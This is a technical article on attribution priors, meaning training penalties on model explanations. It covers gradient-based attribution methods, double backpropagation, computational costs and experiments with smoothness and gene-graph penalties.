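# Attribution Priors: Training Models to Have Smooth, Consistent or Class-Separated Explanations

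## What an attribution prior is

An attribution prior is a term that developers add to a machine-learning model's training objective to shape the explanations of its predictions. Ordinary training scores only the predictions, but this term also penalizes undesirable explanations of which parts of the input contributed to each one. For example, it can penalize explanations in which importance varies erratically from one pixel to the next, or explanations that change drastically after a trivial change to the input.

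Researchers use attribution priors because many different rules can fit the same training data about equally well, and the labels alone do not determine which is right. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, cite a model meant to prioritise care for pneumonia patients, which had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a patient's risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care, but using the rule to decide who should get care would have put those patients in danger. Asthma is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model will be used.

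An explanation can expose a shortcut that accuracy figures don't show. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, argue that if explanations can reveal problems in a model, then constraining them during training may help the model avoid those problems. Ross and colleagues had already noted that this reasoning holds if explanations faithfully describe what the model does. If they don't, training can make the explanation look better without changing the model's behaviour.

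### From a classifier to an attribution

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel intensities or gene expression levels, and returns a probability for each of several classes. Its output also depends on its parameters $\theta$, numbers that training adjusts to lower a loss. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which adds up, over all the examples, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. An example adds about 0.1 to the loss if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The training program differentiates the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

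With $\theta$ held fixed, we can also differentiate one of the model's outputs with respect to each input feature. The result, called the input gradient, gives the rate at which the output would change if each feature changed slightly. Ross and colleagues note that it points at right angles to the model's decision boundary. The input gradient takes little compute, but it has known limitations. Far from the boundary, it can be too small to be informative. It can also be zero for a feature that matters a great deal, because networks contain components whose output stops changing once their input passes a certain level.

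The input gradient is the simplest kind of attribution. An attribution method takes a model and an input and returns a vector $\phi(f, x)$, with one number per feature, that distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the features. There are dozens of these methods. The most important one below is expected gradients, which averages gradients along paths from many reference inputs. Different methods give different results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions. The penalty in an attribution prior always applies to one particular kind of explanation, so a model that satisfies it under one method may not satisfy it under another.

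### Grad-CAM heatmaps

Much of the work on images uses Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer turns an image into a stack of coarse grids, called channels or feature maps, and each grid has high values where the image contains a particular pattern. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns are fairly abstract, such as parts of objects, but the grids still show where they are. Grad-CAM combines these grids into one heatmap for a chosen class $c$.

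It begins by giving each channel $k$ a weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p,q} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{pq}}$$

Here $y^c$ is the model's score for class $c$ before conversion to a probability, $A^k_{pq}$ is the value of channel $k$ at row $p$ and column $q$, and $N$ is the number of cells in the grid. The weight is therefore the average effect on the class score of turning that channel up a little. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

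$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose two channels have weights 2 and −1. A cell where their values are 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A cell where their values are 1 and 4 gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which the ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) changes to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class, since negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located it less well.

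The grid has only 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, so the heatmap is blurry once software enlarges it to the size of the image. But the heatmap is specific to a class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog, whereas several older methods gave nearly the same picture for both. Several vision papers call these heatmaps "attention maps", but they are unrelated to the attention mechanism of a transformer.

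### The objective

Ordinary training often includes a penalty on the parameters themselves, for instance on large values of $\theta$, to discourage needlessly complicated models. Erion and colleagues replace it with a penalty on attributions:

$$\theta = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\,\Omega(\Phi(\theta, X))$$

$X$ is the training data, with one row per example and one column per feature, and $y$ holds the labels. $\mathcal{L}$ is the task loss, such as cross-entropy. $\Phi(\theta, X)$ is the table of attributions. Its entry in row $\ell$, column $i$ is $\phi_i^\ell$, the credit given to feature $i$ for the prediction on example $\ell$. $\Omega$ turns this table into a single number, which is larger when the explanations are worse by the developer's chosen standard. The regularisation strength $\lambda$ sets the weight of this number relative to the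 task loss. $\Phi$ can use any attribution method and $\Omega$ can be any formula, as long as both are differentiable.

Setting $\lambda$ to zero restores ordinary training. $\lambda$ has no natural scale because its effect depends on the units of $\Omega$, so comparing its values across different penalties doesn't show which prior is stronger. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments to give the two parts of the loss similar magnitudes. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, used 0.5 with a different penalty and a mid-sized image network.

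The task loss is essential. A model that ignores its input and always returns the same probabilities has zero gradients everywhere, so its gradient explanations are perfectly smooth and stable even though the model is useless. A penalty on explanations can only help to choose among models that also do the task, and past some value of $\lambda$ we should expect it to make explanations smoother or more stable while reducing accuracy.

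### Why it is called a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the evidence. The most probable parameters given the data are those that maximise the probability of the labels under the model times the prior probability of the parameters. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum to minimise, in which the label term is the cross-entropy loss. If the prior makes a set of explanations $\Phi$ probable in proportion to $e^{-\lambda\Omega(\Phi)}$, the prior term is $\lambda\Omega(\Phi)$ plus a constant, which is the penalty above. A lower penalty therefore means that the explanations were more probable under the prior.

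Different beliefs about the attributions give different penalties. Let $d$ be the difference between the attributions of two neighbouring pixels. A Laplace distribution centred on zero, proportional to $e^{-|d|/b}$, gives a penalty on $|d|$, which Erion and colleagues use for images. A Gaussian, proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, gives a penalty on $d^2$, which they use for related genes. With absolute differences, one jump of 4 receives the same penalty as four jumps of 1. With squares, the single jump receives 16 and the four small jumps receive 4 in total. The Laplace version therefore penalises a few sharp edges, such as the outline of an object, less heavily.

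The Bayesian reading is loose, though. Strictly, a prior is specified before seeing the data, whereas these attributions depend on the training inputs. Erion and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ for their image models by searching over many values and checking accuracy, rather than basing it on the strength of a prior belief in smoothness.

### Naming the evidence, or only describing the explanation

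Ross and colleagues marked the features that ought to be irrelevant in each training example and penalised the input gradient at those positions. This is direct supervision, because someone specifies which features should or should not matter in each example. Erion and colleagues instead penalised relations among attributions. Their penalties encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions, related genes to have similar attributions, or a few features to carry most of the total. The supervision is indirect because these penalties constrain the pattern of attributions without specifying which features should matter or setting a target value for any feature.

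Suppose a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them. Under direct supervision, an annotator outlines the cow and the loss penalises attribution outside the outline, including attribution to the grass. A smoothness penalty does not distinguish the cow from the grass, so a heatmap spread evenly over a meadow satisfies it at least as well as one that follows the animal's outline. An indirect penalty like this might still steer the model away from the grass, perhaps because relying on grass happens to produce rougher or less stable explanations than relying on the cow, but this is not guaranteed.

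Some penalties fall near the border between the two. If Ross and colleagues' marks cover every feature of every example, their penalty shrinks all input gradients and needs no annotator. Drucker and Le Cun had shown in 1992 that shrinking input gradients can improve generalisation. A penalty that treats related genes alike does need biological knowledge, in the form of a graph of which genes are related, but it counts as indirect because the graph doesn't specify which genes matter for the prediction.

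Researchers have not settled on a name for these methods. Ross and colleagues used the term "explanation regularization", and in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) applied it to penalising both explanations that conflict with domain knowledge and explanations that are too complex. "Attribution priors" appeared in June 2019 in the title of the first version of Erion and colleagues' paper, *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors* (2019). In the same month, Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalised the distance between the attributions of words and preset "prior values", which is direct supervision. Erion and colleagues then called the 2017 method of Ross and colleagues the first attribution prior, so in their usage the term covers both kinds.

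Later authors have extended the term further towards methods that give the model target explanations to match. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses "priors" to mean importance scores for individual words, extracted partly from a large language model, which a smaller model learns to match. Every word has a score, though no person assigns it. *Going Beyond XAI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), separates targets from indirect constraints more clearly, with different terms in the objective for "explanation supervision" and "explanation regularization". From here on, "attribution prior" without qualification means the indirect kind, with no human annotation of which features matter.

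### Four kinds of requirement

Indirect penalties differ in the property they reward:

- Smooth or sparse: related features get similar attributions, or a few features get nearly all of the total.
- Stable: a small change to the input changes the explanation little.
- Transformation-consistent: flipping, shifting or scaling an image flips, shifts or scales its heatmap in the same way.
- Class-separated: heatmaps for different classes on the same image highlight different regions.

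Stability has a standard measure, max-sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey define as the largest change in the attribution that any input within distance $r$ of $x$ can produce:

$$\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(f,x')-\phi(f,x)\|$$

A smaller worst-case change in the explanation near $x$ is better, but the worst case is hard to search for at every training step. Gao and colleagues describe a penalty that instead averages the squared change over a neighbourhood of $x$.

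Transformation consistency requires $g(T(x))$ to match $T(g(x))$, where $g(x)$ is the heatmap of image $x$ and $T$ is a transformation such as a shift to the left. Explaining the shifted image should give the same map as shifting the explanation of the original image. The map should therefore move whenever the image moves, whereas stability requires it to stay in place when the image barely changes.

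### Measuring explanations

A heatmap's localisation is easy to confuse with its faithfulness. Localisation is how much of the map falls inside a region that people marked as relevant, while faithfulness is how much the features the map ranks as important drive the model's output.

The pointing game measures localisation by checking whether the highest point of the heatmap lies inside the annotated box around the object. If it does, the heatmap counts as a hit, and the score is the proportion of heatmaps that are hits. Pillai and colleagues use Content Heatmap, which rescales the map to sum to one and reports the share inside the box. A map that peaks on a cow's head but has 60 per cent of its mass on the grass outside the box is a hit in the pointing game but scores only 40 per cent on Content Heatmap.

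The common tools for measuring faithfulness are the deletion and insertion curves from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Deletion starts from the full image and replaces pixels with a constant value, the most important first, while recording the model's probability for the class. If the ranking is right, the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. The starting image is blurred rather than blank because the classifier might label an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon.

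Petsiuk and colleagues devised the curves because they distrusted localisation as a test of explanations. If a model recognises cars partly by the road, an accurate heatmap covers some road and is penalised for it when scored against a box around the car. Conversely, Sarpong and Commey note that a map can overlap perfectly with the human annotation while the model relies on something outside it. For this reason, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), who train models to match human-drawn regions in *Where Not to Learn*, do not treat overlap as proof that the model depends on those regions.

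The faithfulness measures also have weaknesses. A picture with grey holes in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the probability may drop because the picture is strange rather than because the missing pixels are important. One remedy is to delete the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls, but this requires a full retraining for every point on the curve. The evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful is also modest. Selvaraju and colleagues compared its maps with the effect of covering up patches of the image and found an average rank correlation of 0.254 over 2,510 images. This was higher than for the older methods they tested, the weakest of which reached 0.168, but it is far from close agreement.

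These measures are harder to interpret when they are used to evaluate attribution priors. Petsiuk and colleagues compared different explanations of the same model, whereas a study of an attribution prior compares two models, one trained with the penalty and one without. The area under an insertion curve depends on the model's confidence as well as the quality of the ranking, so a model that gives higher probabilities overall can score better on insertion even if its explanations are no better.

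## Computing explanations that can be trained on

To train with a penalty on explanations, a program must compute how each parameter affects the explanation as well as the prediction. The attributions here are built from derivatives, so the program has to differentiate a derivative.

### A gradient of a gradient

Consider a network with one input and one hidden unit, $f(x) = v\,\sigma(wx+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function, the nonlinear step inside a network. Its input gradient is $g = v w\,\sigma'(wx+b)$. If the penalty is $P = g^2$, its derivatives with respect to two of the parameters are

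$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial w} = 2g\,(v\sigma' + v w x\,\sigma''), \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial b} = 2g\,v w\,\sigma''$$

with $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$ taken at $wx+b$. Ordinary training uses only $\sigma'$, the slope of the activation function. The penalty brings in $\sigma''$, the rate at which that slope changes.

For deeper networks, Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats the calculation as ordinary training on a network of twice the depth, made of the original network followed by its own gradient computation. One training step then goes as follows:

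1. The program runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the task loss and stores the values at each layer.
2. It works backwards from the output to the input to get the input gradient, and computes the penalty from it.
3. It differentiates the penalty through the operations of step 2, which takes it from the input end of the network back to the output end.
4. The operations of step 2 used the layer values from step 1, so it also differentiates through step 1, collecting the penalty's derivative with respect to each parameter.
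5. It multiplies these derivatives by $\lambda$, adds those of the task loss and updates the parameters.

Drucker and Le Cun introduced this technique, double backpropagation, in 1992, and current software libraries carry it out automatically. Etmann counts the operations that take the most computation, mostly matrix multiplications and convolutions. An ordinary training step on a network with $L$ layers takes $2L-1$ of them. A penalty on the gradient of the task loss raises this to $4L-1$, and a penalty on the gradient of some other output, such as a class score, generally raises it to $5L-2$. With 50 layers, the three counts are 99, 199 and 248. Memory use also grows, because step 3 needs the intermediate values of step 2.

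Finlay (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoided double backpropagation by estimating the gradient penalty with finite differences, which means shifting the input slightly and measuring how much the loss changes. This method needs only first derivatives with respect to the parameters. Finlay used it to train models on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, in 33 hours on four consumer GPUs. Finlay wrote that double backpropagation does not scale to datasets of this size, but Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, later used it successfully on ImageNet.

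### Why ReLU networks are awkward

A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at an input of 0, where it is undefined. Every term containing $\sigma''$ therefore drops out of the calculation.

In the small network above, let $w=2$, $v=3$, $b=-1$ and $x=1$. The hidden unit receives $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$, so it is on. The input gradient is 6 and the penalty is 36. The derivative of the penalty with respect to $w$ is also 36, so training can reduce the penalty by shrinking $w$. The derivative with respect to the bias $b$ is 0, even though lowering $b$ below −2 would switch the unit off and make the penalty jump from 36 to 0.

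Etmann shows that the same holds in deep ReLU networks when the penalty applies to the gradient of a class score. Training does not stall, because the penalty varies with the weights, but changing the biases has no effect on the penalty except where it jumps. Etmann expects the jumps to do limited harm in practice because training averages the penalty over a batch, and different examples jump at different parameter values.

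Rowan (2025), in *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning*, found a more serious problem when training small networks to solve a differential equation by minimising an objective that contained the gradient of the network's output. The ReLU network failed, even though it could represent the solution. When Rowan started it at the solution, training moved it away to a worse value of the objective. This happened because automatic differentiation in PyTorch, a widely used library, ignores the spike in the second derivative at each kink. Training improved when Rowan estimated the gradients by finite differences, or squared the ReLU so that its slope no longer jumps.

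Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a similar comparison on image classification, with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. They took a trained ResNet-50, a mid-sized convolutional network, and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but no kink. The swap alone cut accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the network for three epochs (passes through the training data) before adding the penalty. With the penalty, the GELU network became about as robust to adversarial perturbations as one trained directly on perturbed images. The ReLU network's accuracy fell sharply under the same penalty, and its robustness barely improved.

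Smooth activations are therefore safer when the penalty is strong, but they aren't necessary. Erion and colleagues used ReLU networks in their experiments on patient data and still obtained better predictions.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Even with smooth activations, the input gradient can be zero for a feature that matters, a problem called saturation. For example, $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ is flat above $x = 1$, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ fell to 0. A penalty on the input gradient has no effect at such a point, however much the model depends on $x$.

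Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function, written as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, to argue against plain gradients. Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$ that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the distance:

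$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The gradient is evaluated at the reference when $\alpha=0$ and at the input when $\alpha=1$. For $\min(x,1)$ with input 2 and reference 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

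The result depends on the reference. With reference 1, the whole line lies in the flat region and the attribution is 0. Averaging over the references 0 and 1 gives 0.5. In images, a black reference gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero there, even if the pixel is part of a black object. Erion and colleagues show this on ImageNet photographs. Using many references avoids always giving zero attribution to pixels of one colour.

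### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues justify their method with axioms, which are properties they think any attribution method should have. Two of these axioms are especially useful when the training loss depends on the attributions.

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

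With several references, the attributions sum to the output minus the mean output at the references (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024). In the example this is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which matches the average above. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness makes the size and sign of an attribution meaningful, because each attribution is a share of a change in the output. In training, completeness also prevents saturation from hiding a dependence, since the attributions can all be zero only if the output equals the reference output, whereas the input gradient can be zero at any flat point.

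Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a reference of 0 for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics also satisfies completeness, but it gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey point out that the axioms single out integrated gradients only after one has fixed the class of methods and the path.

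An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same attributions for any two networks that have the same output for every input. A large network can represent one function with many parameter settings, and training may end at any of them. With an invariant method, training cannot lower the penalty by changing the parameters in ways that leave the function the same. Plain gradients and integrated gradients are invariant. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit back through a network using special rules for each layer, are not. Grad-CAM is not guaranteed to be invariant either, because it uses an internal layer, which can differ between networks with identical outputs.

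### From integrated to expected gradients

The integral in integrated gradients has no simple formula for most networks, so a program approximates it by computing the gradient at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 points. This much computation is practical for explaining a finished model, but a penalty requires it for every example at every training step, and using many references would multiply it again.

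Erion and colleagues designed expected gradients to avoid this. They start by averaging integrated gradients over references from the data distribution $D$, whose density is $p_D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int \Big((x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\Big)\,p_D(x')\,dx'$$

The inner integral gives equal weight to every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so it is an average over a uniformly random $\alpha$. The outer integral weights each reference by its probability, so it is an average over a random reference. The double integral is therefore a single expectation:

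$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\Big[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\Big]$$

We can estimate an expectation by random sampling. For each example, the program picks one other training example as the reference and one random $\alpha$, mixes the two inputs in that proportion, computes the gradient at the mixture and multiplies it by $x_i - x'_i$. It can take the references from the batch already in memory by shifting the batch one position, pairing each example with its neighbour.

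For $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$, with references 0 and 1 equally likely, one draw gives 2 if the reference is 0 and $\alpha$ is below 0.5, which happens with probability one quarter, and 0 otherwise. The draws average to the correct value of 0.5, though no single draw equals it.

Using one draw per step can work for the same reason that training on small batches can. Each step changes the parameters only slightly, so the random errors of successive steps largely cancel. Erion and colleagues found that one explanation of a fixed model takes 100 to 200 draws to settle. With one draw per example, an epoch uses every training example as a reference and makes tens of thousands of draws, and each step requires one extra gradient computation.

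The errors don't cancel exactly, because most penalties are not linear in the attributions. If the penalty squares the attribution, the correct penalty in the example is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, but the average of the squared draws is $\tfrac14 \times 2^2 = 1$. The difference is the variance of the draws, so training with single draws also penalises variation of the gradient across references and along the path.

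Sampling does not solve the ReLU problem either. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)$ with input 2, reference 0 and $c$ between 0 and 2, the integrated gradient is $2-c$, which changes with $c$. But each sampled value is either 2 or 0, so its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. Automatic differentiation therefore misses the effect of the bias, however many samples the program averages.

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) point out that a single draw satisfies neither completeness nor implementation invariance, since two runs on the same model can disagree. When they repeated Erion and colleagues' experiment on predicting patient survival, predictions improved with more references. Erion and colleagues used one reference for small images, but ten for gene expression and all 100 training patients for survival. The evidence that one reference is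 enough comes mainly from images.

### X-gradient: changing the network instead

Hesse and colleagues avoid sampling by restricting the network so that the integral has an exact answer. They require that scaling the input by any factor $\alpha \ge 0$ scales the output by the same factor, $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$. The gradient is then the same at every point on the line from zero to $x$. The average along the line equals the gradient at $x$, and integrated gradients with a zero reference becomes

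$$\mathcal{X}\mathrm{G}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

They name this X-gradient. It takes one gradient computation and satisfies the same axioms as integrated gradients.

Removing the bias from each layer is enough to make many convolutional networks qualify. ReLU and the usual pooling operations already scale as required, but a layer with a bias does not, since $\alpha wx + b$ differs from $\alpha(wx + b)$. A network without biases cannot represent $\min(x,1)$, because placing the kink at 1 requires a bias.

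The restriction has several drawbacks. A network without biases always returns zero for a zero input. The reference is fixed at zero, so a feature whose value is zero never gets credit. The restriction also rules out smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, which help with second-order gradients but do not scale as required. The loss of accuracy on ImageNet was small. The share of images with the correct class among the network's top five guesses fell from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16, and from 92.56% to 91.12% for a version of ResNet-50.

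In the survival experiment, expected gradients needed about 32 references to match X-gradient, and did slightly better with more. Hesse and colleagues timed both methods on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, using one A100 GPU and batches of two. With 32 references, expected gradients took 1.12 seconds per training step and used 14.57 GB of memory. X-gradient was about 130 times faster, at 0.0086 seconds per step, and used 4.21 GB. The gap would be far smaller with one reference, because expected gradients would then also need only one gradient computation for the attribution.

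### Time and memory compared with ordinary training

Computing a Grad-CAM heatmap for a penalty requires the gradient only from the class score back to a late layer, so the backward pass is short. Pillai and colleagues compute two heatmaps per image for contrastive Grad-CAM consistency, which rewards heatmaps that follow the image when it is transformed. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, measured the overhead of the same penalty on ViT-B, a vision transformer, using a newer gradient-based heatmap in place of Grad-CAM.

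| Penalised explanation | Setting | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | Swin-B vision transformer, ImageNet, eight V100 GPUs, one batch | 0.749 s | 1.848 s |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points (Liu and Avci) | Small text classifier, one V100 GPU, full training | 1 min | 30 min |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points (Liu and Avci) | Same | 1 min | 6 min |
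| Contrastive heatmaps (Pillai and colleagues) | ResNet-50, ImageNet, two Titan RTX GPUs, full training | about 70 h | about 100 h |
| Contrastive heatmaps (Jiao and colleagues) | ViT-B, ImageNet, one A100 GPU, one epoch | 2.6 h, 33.7 GB | 5.4 h, 64.2 GB |

Later papers usually cite the 30-fold slowdown for integrated gradients, but that figure depends heavily on the number of points. It also understates the full slowdown, because Liu and Avci did not pass the penalty's derivatives back to the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. They left this step out partly because the second derivatives were slow to compute.

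On ViT-B, the penalty nearly doubles memory use, so memory may be a tighter limit than time. Jiao and colleagues' own method, which finds important image regions by search instead of gradients, also took 5.4 hours but used only 38.9 GB. They attribute the lower memory use to avoiding second-order gradients. The method saves time by applying the penalty at only one training step in 20.

Timings can also mislead when methods train different parts of a network. The paper introducing contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which penalises scores for groups of features, reported that expected gradients was too slow and used too much memory to run on a set of skin cancer images. Erion and colleagues repeated the comparison while training all of VGG16, and expected gradients was faster and used less memory. CDEP had appeared fast because it was run with all but the last layers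 frozen and the image features computed in advance. Erion and colleagues accept that CDEP may be more efficient when a penalty concerns only a few groups of features and most of the network stays fixed. A smoothness penalty needs a score for every pixel, and CDEP would need an extra pass through the network for each one.

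## Smooth, graph-based and sparse attributions

Erion and colleagues use three penalties, one each for images, gene expression and patient records. Each penalty sums differences between attributions computed with expected gradients. The image and gene penalties favor small differences, while the patient-record penalty favors large ones.

### Total variation for images

The image penalty is the total variation of the attribution map. It sums the absolute differences between each pixel's attribution and the attributions of the pixels below it and to its right:

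$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_\ell \sum_{i,j} |\phi^\ell_{i+1,j} - \phi^\ell_{i,j}| + |\phi^\ell_{i,j+1} - \phi^\ell_{i,j}|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel in image $\ell$. A map with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has two vertical and two horizontal differences, each equal to 1, so it scores 4. A map with 0.5 everywhere has the same sum but scores 0. A map with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) scores 2.

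If a map contains only zeros and ones, and the ones don't touch the edge of the image, its total variation is the perimeter of the highlighted region. A three-by-three block of pixels scores 12, while a line of nine pixels scores 20. The penalty is therefore lower for compact patches than for thin lines of the same area, even though both are connected.

A network could also lower this penalty without making its attributions smoother. Dividing all its class scores by ten leaves the predicted class unchanged but shrinks the attributions and their total variation tenfold. Erion and colleagues prevented this by first dividing each map by its standard deviation. The map with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) then has a penalty of 8, and so does a copy with every value divided by ten.

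They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and the larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each method they trained five networks from different random starting points, then added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the test images. At high noise levels on CIFAR-10, the networks trained with the penalty were more than twice as accurate as ordinary ones. Applying the same penalty to plain input gradients did not have this effect.

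On clean images, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, so the number of errors more than doubled. The size of this loss depends on how Erion and colleagues chose the regularisation strength $\lambda$. They took the value with the smoothest attributions that kept test accuracy within a set distance of the ordinary network's, which was 1% for MNIST and 10% for CIFAR-10. This rule selects nearly as much smoothing as is possible without ruining accuracy. They tried values a factor of ten apart, and at the next value up accuracy fell to chance, as the supplement to their preprint shows.

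With a 1% limit on CIFAR-10, the rule gave a $\lambda$ ten times smaller. Clean accuracy was 92.5%, against 93.0% for the ordinary network, and the gain in robustness was small. Penalising plain gradients also gave a small gain. The large gain on CIFAR-10 and the clear advantage of expected gradients over plain ones therefore appeared only with the larger $\lambda$, which lowered accuracy by eight percentage points.

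Clean accuracy fell on the other image collections as well. On MNIST it went from 99.25% to 98.36%. On ImageNet, Erion and colleagues continued training a pretrained VGG16 with the penalty. Its accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one epoch, and to 67.4% after a further quarter of an epoch at twice the penalty strength. The ImageNet maps looked cleaner under integrated gradients and plain gradients too, although the penalty applied only to expected gradients. Erion and colleagues took this as a sign that the network itself had come to treat pixels more smoothly.

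The robustness to noise can be partly explained by the way a smoothness penalty spreads weight across pixels. Consider a linear model of four pixels with weights 1, 0, 0 and 1. Independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on each pixel changes its output with variance $2\sigma^2$, because the weights enter as squares. With four weights of 0.5, which have the same sum, the variance is only $\sigma^2$. For a fixed total weight, an even spread minimises the effect of noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, which is the kind used in the test. It gives no protection against a change that shifts all pixels together, such as a brighter exposure, because both models respond to that equally. The test therefore rather favours a smoothness penalty. The sampling in expected gradients also contributed. When Erion and colleagues compared their method with a penalty on standard integrated gradients,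 they traced most of the extra robustness to computing the gradient at random points on the path instead of fixed ones.

### A graph penalty for genes

Genes have no rows and columns, but biologists have mapped which ones interact. For gene expression, Erion and colleagues first average the size of each gene's attribution over all $n$ samples, $\bar\phi_i = \frac1n\sum_\ell|\phi_i^\ell|$, and then penalise squared differences between interacting genes:

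$$\Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j)^2 = \bar\phi^{\,T} L\,\bar\phi$$

$W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between genes $i$ and $j$. $L$ is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each gene's total connection strength on the diagonal and $-W_{ij}$ everywhere else. Erion and colleagues sum over all $i$ and $j$, which counts every pair twice, so their sum is twice the matrix expression. The factor of 2 only changes the scale of $\lambda$.

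Suppose gene A interacts with B, and B with C, both with strength 1. If the average attributions of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 1, the penalty is $(3-1)^2 + (1-1)^2 = 4$. Moving one unit of attribution from A to B changes them to 2, 2 and 1, and the penalty falls to 1.

The task was to predict how well a drug kills the tumour cells of patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The data covered 30,816 pairings of 218 patients with 145 drugs. Each input was a patient's gene expression and the identity of the drug. Erion and colleagues put each patient's samples entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so the test measured performance on new patients. Their graph came from HumanBase, a database of gene interactions in particular tissues. They trained a network with two hidden layers in the ordinary way, then trained it for five more epochs, alternating between the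 task loss and the graph penalty.

The network with the penalty explained more of the variation in drug response than the ordinary network (P = 0.002 over ten retrainings). The improvement was modest, as all the methods explained between 34% and 40% of the variance. The network with the penalty also beat a graph convolutional network, which builds the graph into its architecture.

The controls make this the most informative of the three experiments:

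- Erion and colleagues replaced the biological graph with a random one that had the same number of connections. The result did not differ significantly from that of the ordinary network (P = 0.23).
- A penalty that shrank all attributions equally did not help significantly either (P = 0.12).
- Five extra epochs without any penalty made no significant difference (P = 0.76).
- The graph penalty on plain gradients was not significantly better than ordinary training.

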